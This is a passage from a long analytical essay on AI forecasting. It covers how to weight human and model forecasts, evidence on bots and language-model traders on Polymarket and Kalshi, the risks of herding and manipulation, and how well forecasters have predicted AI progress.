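Schoenegger and colleagues found no difference between more and less skilled people in how much the assistants helped. But they measured skill with a few quick forecasts, and the experiment could have missed a difference half as large as the average gain.

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) ran a pilot with newer models on live Polymarket questions that settled between November 2025 and January 2026. People worked in teams of three, and each entered their own probability. Ming sorted those who had an AI by how they had used it.

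| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, average of four | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The 42 people with an AI averaged about 0.135, only slightly better than people without one and much worse than the models alone. This comparison is the most useful because it doesn't depend on how Ming sorted people afterwards. Most people with an AI would have done better by copying the model exactly. Even those who mostly adopted the model's answers did worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071, so they must have changed some answers for the worse or copied selectively.

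The nine people who worked through questions with the AI did very well, but they are too few to support a general rule. They were also spread over only a handful of teams, and members of a team discussed the same questions, so their scores are not independent. The nine scored higher than the others on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning, and their results might reflect those traits instead of the way they used the AI. Ming writes that they matched or exceeded the market, though their average score was slightly worse than the market's.

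Among people without AI, those with higher scores on reasoning tests made more accurate forecasts, with a correlation of about −0.45 between test score and forecasting error. The correlation was about −0.1 among people with AI. A good AI may therefore narrow the gap in accuracy between strong and weak reasoners, although the sample is small.

### The best weights for two forecasts

The manager's problem has an exact solution if the two forecasters' typical errors are known. Let the model's errors have variance M and the person's have variance H, and let r be the correlation between them. Errors here are gaps from the best probability that the available information allows, which leaves out the unavoidable part, and neither forecaster leans consistently one way. If the final forecast gives the person a weight of w and the model the rest, its error variance is

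w²H + (1 − w)²M + 2w(1 − w)C

where C, the covariance, is r√(MH). The variance is lowest when

w = (M − C) / (M + H − 2C)

Suppose the model is typically off by 10 percentage points and the person by 12. If the model's error variance is scaled to 1, the person's is 1.44. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.5, the covariance C is 0.6 and the best weight on the person's forecast is 0.4/1.24, or about a third. The combined variance is then 0.87, so including the less accurate person's forecast reduces the typical error from the model's 10 points to about 9.3.

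| Correlation between errors | Person's best weight | Variance with the best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 21% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 0.83 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.11 |

As when a strong model is paired with a weaker one, the less accurate forecaster gets no positive weight above a certain correlation, here √(M/H), or 0.83. Above that, the formula gives the person's forecast a negative weight, which would mean moving away from it. Few people could estimate the correlation well enough to try this, so deferring to the model is the sensible choice.

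Small mistakes in the weight do little harm. The combined forecast beats the model alone as long as the person's weight is less than twice the best weight, so at a correlation of 0.5 any weight below about 65% is an improvement. People in the advice experiment gave their own forecasts a weight of 35% to 45%. In this example, those weights would improve on the model alone at a correlation of 0.5, but at 0.7 a weight of 45% would be slightly too high to do so.

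The weight a person's own forecast should get alongside the model's depends heavily on how skilled the person is relative to the model. If the person's errors are typically twice as large as the model's, their forecast should get no weight once the correlation between the two sets of errors passes 0.5. If the two are equally accurate, each forecast should get half the weight at any correlation below 1, and at a correlation of 0.6 the average has an error variance 20% lower than either forecast alone. An ordinary user may therefore be right to defer to a model that a superforecaster should only partly follow.

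Few users know these numbers, and learning them takes time. If a person and a model typically differ by 15 percentage points, it takes roughly 180 settled questions to distinguish a 0.02 difference in their Brier scores from luck. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied how a person can safely use an AI's forecasts without knowing how accurate the AI is. If the person's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, and the AI has at least some skill, moving slightly towards the AI's forecast is guaranteed to improve the person's accuracy on average. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI's minimum skill is large enough to outweigh the shared error.

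Byun and Wilder combined GPT-5's forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments with people's forecasts. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.22, and the combined forecasts had 2.7% less error than recalibrated human forecasts alone. When they prompted GPT-5 to argue against the obvious answer, its own forecasts became worse, but the correlation fell to −0.34 and the reduction in error rose to 6.5%. They also report an error correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench questions, but that figure is hard to trust because the human forecasts in that comparison have an average squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always forecasting 50%.

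### "Superforecasters plus AI" or AI alone

Good Judgment argues for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". It uses AI to help write questions and reports but keeps people involved in every client forecast. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch expects machines to do extremely well where data are plentiful and conditions are stable. Hatch considers geopolitics, policy and strategic risk harder because data are sparse and much of the work is asking the right question.

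This position fits the formula if superforecasters are about as accurate as the best systems, as the recent Metaculus results suggest for Pros, and make different mistakes. Alur and colleagues' backtest on busy markets supports it indirectly, since a weighted average of the AI forecast and the market price beat both. But a market price combines many people's judgement, and one analyst's opinion may add much less. Good Judgment cites no test of its own combination. Hatch also says that nobody has compared people and AI directly on the hard cases and that anyone declaring a winner there is guessing. That applies equally to the claim that people will keep their advantage.

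The opposing view is that a person who overrides a better forecaster mostly adds noise. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which people and models predicted how well new ventures would do. Combining the best human expert's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than using Gemini's alone, and no other pairing of a person with a model showed a benefit. The people and models made their forecasts separately and the study combined them afterward, so it doesn't rule out gains from people working with a model.

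Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where for about a decade a person working with a computer could make a decisive difference, until computers became too strong for human help to matter. But the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. If they are right, the forecasts of the best human teams will still deserve some weight.

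Overriding the AI on a single question requires stronger evidence than people may realize. Moving a forecast from 80% to 60% helps only if the right probability is below 70%, and if 80% was right, it raises the expected Brier score by 0.04 (lower is better). Moving to 70% helps if the right probability is below 75%, and raises the expected score by only 0.01 if 80% was right. A manager who has heard privately that the supplier missed a loan payment may well have grounds for a large change, but if they can put that information into words, they can also give it to the AI and ask again.

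The Astral Codex Ten blogger describes overriding two AI systems that gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, a cause the blogger's movement had put money into. The blogger admitted that this was "a bad look" but argued that the systems aren't good at such unusual questions. That argument is reasonable, since most tests cover short-term, conventional questions. Overriding a forecast in favour of a cause one supports is still suspect, because hope pushes a person's errors in one direction and the formula assumes they are unbiased.

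### Losing the skill to notice errors

People who always defer to the assistant stop making forecasts of their own, and may lose the ability to notice when it is failing. Harford compares asking an AI for a forecast with asking it to write an essay, where the user skips the thinking that drafting requires. Harford also cites research by Philip Tetlock and others in which taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarization. This is evidence that making forecasts has benefits beyond the forecasts themselves, but not that people who defer get worse at forecasting.

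In Ming's pilot, brain recordings of seven volunteers suggested that people who adopted the AI's answers were making less mental effort, but the sample is tiny and researchers dispute whether the signal measures effort. Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a model trained to ask questions and withhold answers. Those who would otherwise have copied it scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that their advantage had come from the AI's answers, and that a few sessions had not made them worse than people who had never used the AI. Measuring a loss of skill would require testing people without the AI after they had deferred to it for months. Users rated their satisfaction with the questioning model at 1 or 2 out of 10.

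The formula shows how much it could help people to keep their own forecasting skill. Suppose an update raises the model's typical error from 10 points to 20, while the person's stays at 12 and the correlation stays at 0.5. The best weight on the person's forecast rises from 32% to 92%, and the combined forecast has a typical error of about 12 points. Someone who can no longer forecast has only the model's forecast, with its typical error of 20 points.

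Writing down a forecast before looking at the AI's would keep a person in practice and provide the record needed to estimate the weights. It would also make a sudden change in the model easier to spot, because the two forecasts would start to disagree more often. But it doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In Ming's pilot, the people who began with a guess and used the AI to check it had the worst scores, probably because they used the AI to confirm what they already believed.

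## AI traders on prediction markets

Some people use programs to place bets for them, rather than just consulting an AI forecaster. Automated accounts make most of the trades on Polymarket, and a few have made a lot of money. Many of these programs make no forecasts, so their profits are poor evidence that language models can beat a market.

### How much of the trading is automated

Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, which lets outsiders study every account. In *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), the data company Bitquery examined 1.65 billion trades made between September 2025 and August 2026. It counted an account as automated if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 0.5% of accounts met this test, but they were responsible for 63% of the trades and 28% of the money traded.

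The share of trades overstates the bots' importance because many of their trades are tiny. Some trading on Polymarket is also artificial. Columbia University research reported by Fortune (2025) found that users rapidly buying and selling the same contracts accounted for an average of 25% of trading over three years. But Bitquery's test misses programs that act slowly or take breaks.

Automated accounts' share of the money traded was 55% in markets within 15 minutes of settling, but only 16% in markets with more than a week to run.

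Kalshi has no public ledger, so there is less evidence about its traders. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that people with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of users in Kalshi's election markets but traded 79% of the money. Some of them may be professionals who watch the market all day.

None of these figures shows how many bots use language models. An arbitrage program doesn't need to forecast the event. If Yes costs 48 cents and No costs 49, it buys both for 97 cents and collects $1 whatever happens. According to DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to 'bot-like' bettors*, one study put arbitrage profits on Polymarket at $40 million in a year. Some other programs act as market makers, offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and others react to news faster than people can.

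A language model that searches the web before each bet is much slower. Bitquery's test would probably miss most such agents, so its 63% consists largely of simpler programs. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* does describe a forecasting agent, Polystrat, which trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user.

### Who makes money

In the April 2026 Bloomberg article *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino analysed every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025. They counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made 1,000 trades in total. Together the bots made $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts, and most of the bots lost money.

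Joshua Della Vedova, the business professor who devised this definition, found that the bots were no better than ordinary traders at picking winners. Ordinary traders picked the right side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders were right about half the time and made $133 million, according to the study's abstract in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* The bots traded earlier and at better prices. Someone who buys a contract for 95 cents when it has a 90% chance of paying out $1 will usually be right but lose five cents per contract on average.

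Bitquery's figures show worse results for bots than Bloomberg's do. In markets that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026, automated accounts lost $0.5 million before fees and $2.8 million after them. All other accounts made $0.8 million before fees and lost $3.9 million after them. The sample covers only nine days and excludes markets that ran longer. The two definitions also select different accounts, since Bloomberg's can include people who trade often. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 11% of Polymarket users made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, and that the typical user in this group lost about $140.

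### Language models trading in live markets

Prophet Arena is a benchmark that asks language models to forecast events on Kalshi. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports. Every model received the same news and the current market price. The best model, GPT-5, had a Brier score of 0.184, against 0.187 for the market price, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

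The researchers also simulated betting $1 on each market, choosing the side that was better value according to the model's forecast. GPT-5 got back 94 cents per dollar, Claude Sonnet 4 got 91 and Llama 4 Scout got 81. Using the market price as the forecast returned 90 cents, so GPT-5 lost less than a bettor with no special knowledge would, but it still lost money.

A forecaster can match the market's Brier score and still lose money, because small errors on unlikely events affect betting returns far more than they affect the score. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 2 cents, the model's forecast is 3%, and the true chance is 1%. The model's expected Brier score is 0.0003 worse than the market's, but a trader who bets $1 on the model's forecast buys 50 contracts, which together are worth 50 cents on average.

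Models did best relative to the market well before an event, when some beat it. In the last few hours, prices reflected breaking news faster than the models' forecasts did.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each model could search the web, take notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, with no more than 15% of its account in any one market. From 9 February the models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could choose any market instead of picking from a fixed list.

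| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 95 | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 18 | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 127 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 86 | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 155 | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0 | 0.0% |

All six models lost heavily on Kalshi. Trading costs can't fully explain this, since the model that traded least lost most. The losses on Polymarket were much smaller, but the models traded there for half as long and made about a third as many trades per day, so this is weak evidence that they chose better markets. The six losses are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the models bet on the same markets in the same weeks and tend to share errors.

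Newer models traded with simulated money for three days. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6% on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10%, but three days is too short to draw conclusions from either result.

*Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes a rival benchmark, argues that profit depends on timing, bet size and risk as well as forecasting skill. This criticism is fair, and some evidence supports it. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed past markets using the same forecaster and found that rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk improved the results considerably, though the sample was modest. A model that loses money may therefore still be a useful forecaster.

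Language models have done no better in cryptocurrency markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents, all running the model Qwen3-235B, that traded their users' money in 12 tokens for 21 days. Neither they nor a second group of agents showed any ability to predict which way prices would move.

### The $35 that became $2 million

The best-known success story comes from a founder of Preseen, who told the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The blogger believed it, but the company would benefit if customers did too, so the story is best treated as a claim rather than an established fact. The blog describes the gain as 100,000-fold, but going from $35 to $2 million is a gain of about 57,000-fold.

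If the figures are right, luck probably doesn't explain the gain. Someone making fair bets would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of gaining that much, and Preseen's bot has done well in Metaculus tournaments. But the figures don't show whether the money came from better forecasts, speed or arbitrage. The founder said the gain couldn't be repeated because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

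In *Prediction Market Betting*, Lightning Rod makes the more modest claim that its small model made a simulated profit on 251 Polymarket questions while leading models lost money. Simulated trades avoid some of the difficulties of real ones, such as finding someone willing to trade at the quoted price.

### How a price gathers information

Suppose a contract trades at 60 cents and a trader learns something that makes the event less likely. The trader sells, and the price falls. Other traders notice the fall, suspect that the seller knows something, and lower their own estimates. In this way, the price can come to reflect more information than any single trader has.

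Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language models can combine their private information by trading. Three AI traders each received different private clues that together settled the answer to a yes-or-no question. Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models. In the two easiest versions, the typical market gave the right answer a probability of almost 100%. In a harder version the probability reached 73%, and in the hardest it stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing. The hardest version requires traders to reason about what others know about what others know, and people in similar experiments usually manage only about two steps of this reasoning.

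Galanis repeated the test in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but still failed in the hardest, where they tended to stay near 50% instead of being confidently wrong.

Each trader in these experiments had different clues. On a real market, a thousand traders who ask the same model about the same news will have roughly the same opinion. The price then reflects that one opinion, and heavy trading makes the price look better informed than it is.

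### The Grossman–Stiglitz argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't reflect all information if information costs money to obtain. If they did, traders who paid for research would gain nothing from it, so nobody would pay for it and prices could not reflect it. Instead, the market settles where prices are wrong by just enough to repay the people who do the research.

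Suppose research on a question costs $500 and a trader can buy 10,000 contracts near the current price. The research is profitable only if the price is wrong by more than 5 cents. If only 100 contracts are for sale, the price would have to be wrong by more than $5. That is impossible because a contract pays at most $1, so nobody will research that market for profit.

Informed traders profit from other traders' losses. On Kalshi's election markets, people who placed a single trade lost 56% of their money on average, while those with more than 5,000 trades gained 1.5%. Many of those who lost money were probably betting for fun or to support a candidate.

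An AI forecast that costs $8, as FutureSearch's did, pays for itself if 10,000 contracts are available and the price is wrong by a tenth of a cent, though the main cost is then the gap between buying and selling prices, which is often 2 to 5 cents. If only 100 contracts are available, the price must be wrong by more than 8 cents. Cheaper research should therefore make prices more accurate, provided that the AI finds information the price doesn't already reflect.

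### When the forecaster reads the price

A forecaster that mostly repeats the price could have the opposite effect. Take a contract on whether a supplier will stay in business:

1. The contract trades at 60 cents because several traders have researched the company.
2. Those traders switch to a cheap AI forecaster, which reads the price and answers 60%.
3. They see no gap worth trading on, so they stop researching the company and stop trading.
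4. The supplier misses a loan payment, and no newspaper reports it. Earlier, one of the traders might have found out and sold. Now the price stays at 60 cents, and so does the forecast.
5. New users see that the forecast and the price agree, and trust both more.
6. The price stays wrong until the error is large enough to repay somebody for investigating independently.

The last step limits the damage in a busy market, where a small pricing error is enough to attract a researcher, but in a thin market the price could stay badly wrong for a long time.

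A forecaster that only partly follows the price can cause a different error. Suppose the price is 60 cents, the AI's own evidence points to 70%, and it gives the price 80% of the weight. It forecasts 62%, which may be the best estimate available. Traders who trust it buy until the price reaches 62 cents. The AI then uses the new price and forecasts 63.6%. After ten rounds the price is about 69 cents, because each round counts the AI's evidence again, and the original traders' information has almost disappeared from the price. Trading costs would slow this down, since a two-cent gap is rarely worth trading on. Anyone who still had the original information could also profit by selling.

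Evidence from ordinary financial markets is mixed. Galanis cites studies in which algorithmic trading made markets more efficient, and another in which it reduced the incentive to gather information, so prices reflected less about companies' real value. These studies concern fast trading programs, which may have different effects from language models that use the market price in their forecasts.

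### The case for cheap forecasters

The strongest argument for AI traders is that most markets get little attention. The magazine Asterisk counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures, and half of them had less than $82,000 of trading. Few people would spend days researching a market that size, but an AI could check all of them every morning. Tiwari and colleagues found that language models improved forecasts most where participation was low, which supports this argument.

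A few informed traders may be enough to improve a market's forecasts. Galanis cites a study of real prediction markets in which informed traders were a small minority, but markets with them forecast better than markets without them. In a market full of traders who copy the current price, AI traders with independent information can profit from the copiers' errors and correct the price by trading.

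Prediction market prices still contain errors for traders to correct. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found that buyers of unlikely outcomes on Polymarket lost money on average between 2022 and 2026, so these outcomes were overpriced. That average pools all the years, so it doesn't show whether the error has shrunk as AI traders arrived. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) found that Polymarket prices contain little information about when an event will happen, although traders won and lost more money over dates than over whether events would happen.

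### Do AI traders herd?

Herding means following other people's trades instead of one's own information. If the first two buyers of a contract are wrong, a third trader with a private reason to sell may copy them and buy, so a fourth sees three buyers.

According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading, Federal Reserve experiments found that language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. Another study found that models copied analysts' ratings when the ratings were in their prompts. The studies used different settings, and according to the survey, nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

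*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in laboratory markets where human traders usually produce bubbles and crashes. The models kept prices close to the asset's real value, but their strategies and final results were more alike than people's. Some other simulations with AI traders have produced bubbles.

AI traders that herd less aren't necessarily more independent. In the usual herding experiment each trader has different information, but in a real market many agents read the same articles using the same model, so they can all buy at once without looking at each other's trades. Letting them communicate may add to the problem. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) found that agents trading in live markets while posting on shared message boards picked up the same formulaic phrases. It also cites research in which changing the structure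 of the group controlled herding better than telling the agents not to herd.

### Manipulation

The clearest documented case of manipulation on Polymarket doesn't depend on language models. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu, studies contracts on whether bitcoin's price will rise or fall over five minutes. If the price is almost unchanged shortly before the deadline, a trader who holds Up contracts can buy enough bitcoin to push it above its starting level. The loss on the bitcoin may be much smaller than the winnings on the contracts. Bitcoin Magazine's *Traders Took $8.2 Million From Polymarket's Five-Minute Bitcoin Bets, Study Found* reports that the money went from ordinary bettors to a small group of manipulators.

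The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found signs of insider trading, especially in markets on military action, and warned that fast traders can spot the suspicious bets on the public ledger and copy them. Copying these bets moves the insider's information into the price sooner. But a manipulator could exploit programs that copy other accounts by placing bets that look like an insider's, waiting for the programs to follow and then selling to them.

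Manipulators could similarly use false news against traders who rely on language models. One could buy 5,000 contracts at 20 cents, publish an invented report on a plausible-looking website and wait for AI forecasters to find it. If the forecasters raise their estimates and traders push the price to 35 cents, the manipulator can sell for a profit of $750. This would be easier when forecasters share sources. Metaculus' own best bots relied on the same news service, so a false story there could have reached all of them.

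A manipulator could also move the market price directly. Buying 1,000 contracts at an average of 40 cents when they are worth 30 cents means an expected loss of about $100. In a thin market, that might be enough to raise the price to 50 cents. An AI that relies on the price would then tell its users that the event has about an even chance. A political campaign might consider $100 a small price for making its candidate look electable.

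Traders have an incentive to reverse an artificial price move, but it may not be strong enough. Galanis cites a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi, who randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. In Galanis' own experiment, starting the price at 30% or 70% instead of 50% made no difference on average to AI traders' final prices, but it did in the hardest version. AI traders with their own information can therefore undo a false price when the question is easy enough for them, but a forecaster whose only information is the price cannot tell that anyone has moved it.

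## Forecasts used for strategy: AI progress and the effects of policies

A government or company planning ahead usually needs more than one probability. As de Neufville explains, decision-makers also want to know why an outcome is likely, what would change it and how the alternatives compare. That can take dozens of forecasts for one decision. This is rarely practical with paid superforecasters but easy with AI systems, which answer almost any question in minutes for a few dollars.

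Researchers have measured the accuracy of language model forecasters mainly on short-term questions, where Wilson found the best bots about level with Metaculus' Pros. Planners also want to know how fast a technology will advance and what effects a policy would have, and the evidence gives much less reason to trust these forecasters on either kind of question.

### Who plans with AI forecasts

Most published accounts describe expected uses of AI forecasters, not actual ones. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects businesses to ask them how much a new product line would earn, political consultants to ask how an advertisement would change a candidate's chances, and defence analysts to cite their forecasts when arguing for one fighter jet over another. He thinks AI safety organizations could be early users, since they already take forecasts seriously and could apply them to grants and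 policy proposals.

Finance has gone furthest in using language model forecasts for strategy. Bridgewater's AI unit built the AIA Forecaster, and a founder of FutureSearch told Astral Codex Ten that the company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. The blogger believed this but acknowledged that it could be luck. FutureSearch also sells conditional forecasts. According to its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a customer can submit a list of companies with one assumption about the economy and get a forecast for each company under that assumption.

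Documented cases of a government relying on an AI forecast are hard to find. The RAND Forecasting Initiative collects forecasts for policymakers, but it was designed to get them from a crowd of people. Google DeepMind used human superforecasters to forecast the risks from one of its models.

Expert human forecasters reviewed the reasoning of leading AI forecasting systems for Liptay and colleagues. They found that the systems' main strategic errors were in judging the incentives of political and business leaders, and whether those leaders would do what they had announced.

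### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks and answered shorter-term questions that would show how accurate they were. Three questions were about how well AI systems would score by mid-2025 on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The superforecasters put the chances of scores at least as high as those AI systems reached at 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, respectively, and the experts put them at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

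Across 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. They overestimated progress on climate technology, so they did not underestimate every technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

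Todd (2026) compared other forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd is a member of the LEAP panel, and Todd's own forecast, in the first row, was higher than most.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
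| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off in forecasting AI progress, AI experts were somewhat closer, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Things the company heads expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to score and has argued publicly that very capable AI may arrive by 2030, so the selection could be slanted, but most of the figures are easy to check.

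Not all the errors were underestimates. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters underestimated how capable AI would become and how much it would earn, but they were right that it would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. A ministry planning for job losses therefore has less reason to distrust the panel than one planning for AI that can find flaws in software.

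### What counts as solving a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved one by the start of 2026. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of that kind. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

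On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians and running on an unreleased model, had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the prize problems.

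Whether the 5% forecast was a bad miss depends on the resolution criteria, and Alexander doesn't give the question's wording. If a computer-checked proof was enough, the question resolved as Yes in September, and the forecast's Brier score is 0.90. If the Clay Institute had to recognize the solution, the question will resolve as No.

LEAP asked its panel for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained that a solution counts only once the Clay Institute accepts it. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. To count by 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025,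 so Mayland gave that date a 2% chance.

The 2% forecast will probably get an almost perfect score. But a planner who took it as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misled, because AI proved two of the problems in 2026. Todd calls a forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", but it should also score well if it was made for the same LEAP question.

The panel's 2030 forecasts are more likely to look bad. The median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, and Mayland's forecast was 40%. The Clay Institute will have time to recognize either proof by then, although mathematicians disagree about OpenAI's, the first of the two. According to Scientific American, that proof solves the problem as written but depends on an outside force acting on the fluid, which many experts had not pictured as part of the problem.

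Differently worded questions would give different answers. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that an AI "operating independently" solve the problem and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, the median date from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Mathematicians directed the agents in OpenAI's project, so it's unclear whether that proof would count even after publication.

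### Why starting from the status quo fails here

Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, and Metaculus prompts its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo. One Millennium problem has been solved in about 26 years, a rate of roughly 4% a year, which is close to the 5% that forecasters gave. Mayland thought even 4% was too high, because the problems had been open for about a century on average and only one had been solved.

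Those rates describe human mathematicians before AI agents existed. They would be a good guide to 2026 if the same people were working with the same tools, but thousands of AI agents were now working too, and the earlier rates contain no information about their effect.

A second difficulty is that the status quo in AI is rapid change. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who expects two more points every six months predicts 10% after another year and a half. One who expects the score to keep doubling predicts 32%. Todd admits to reading early scores the first way. Neither rule works for long, since scores can't pass 100%, but the second has been much closer in the early stages.

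Todd made another understandable mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast about halfway between the fast trend and the slower one before it. Hedging this way is sensible for any single question, but if the fast trend continues, it makes every forecast too low at once.

Outsiders also couldn't use the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, so they had little to go on except what company leaders told them. At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and press reports later suggested it was Navier–Stokes. The proof came about 20 months after his statement, from a rival company. Mayland thought the biggest factor was how far to trust Hassabis, and gave a forecast for 2030 that was twice the panel's median. Company leaders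 have reasons to exaggerate, but a forecaster who discounted everything they said would have done worse on this question.

Language models probably have an extra handicap when they forecast AI progress. They learn what AI can do from text written before their own release, so their starting assumptions describe weaker systems than themselves. Searching the news helps, but only if they find the recent results and give them more weight than the large amount of older text.

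### Do the misses prove miscalibration?

Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasts of AI progress. If a forecaster gives events a 5% chance, one in 20 of them should happen, and people remember and write about the ones that happen more than the ones that don't. A few surprises on their own are therefore weak evidence of a problem.

How strongly the three benchmark results count against the 2022 forecasts depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 740 that all three would be so high, and the experts' imply about 1 in 43. But the same advances in language models raise scores on all three benchmarks. If the scores always rose together, the chance would be 7.2% for the superforecasters and 21.4% for the experts. In that case, the experts' forecasts could easily have been reasonable,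 but the superforecasters' would still look doubtful.

Shared causes can explain many misses in one survey, but they are a weaker explanation for misses in successive surveys, because forecasters who learn from each result should be too high next time about as often as too low. If each median is equally likely to be too high or too low, three in a row will be too low about one time in eight. Such a run would be unremarkable if the misses were small, but some results came four or five years earlier than the median forecast.

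Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey in which 352 AI scientists had forecast 32 milestones six years before ChatGPT, and found that their forecasts had been about right overall. The recent errors may therefore come from the speed-up since 2024 rather than a permanent bias.

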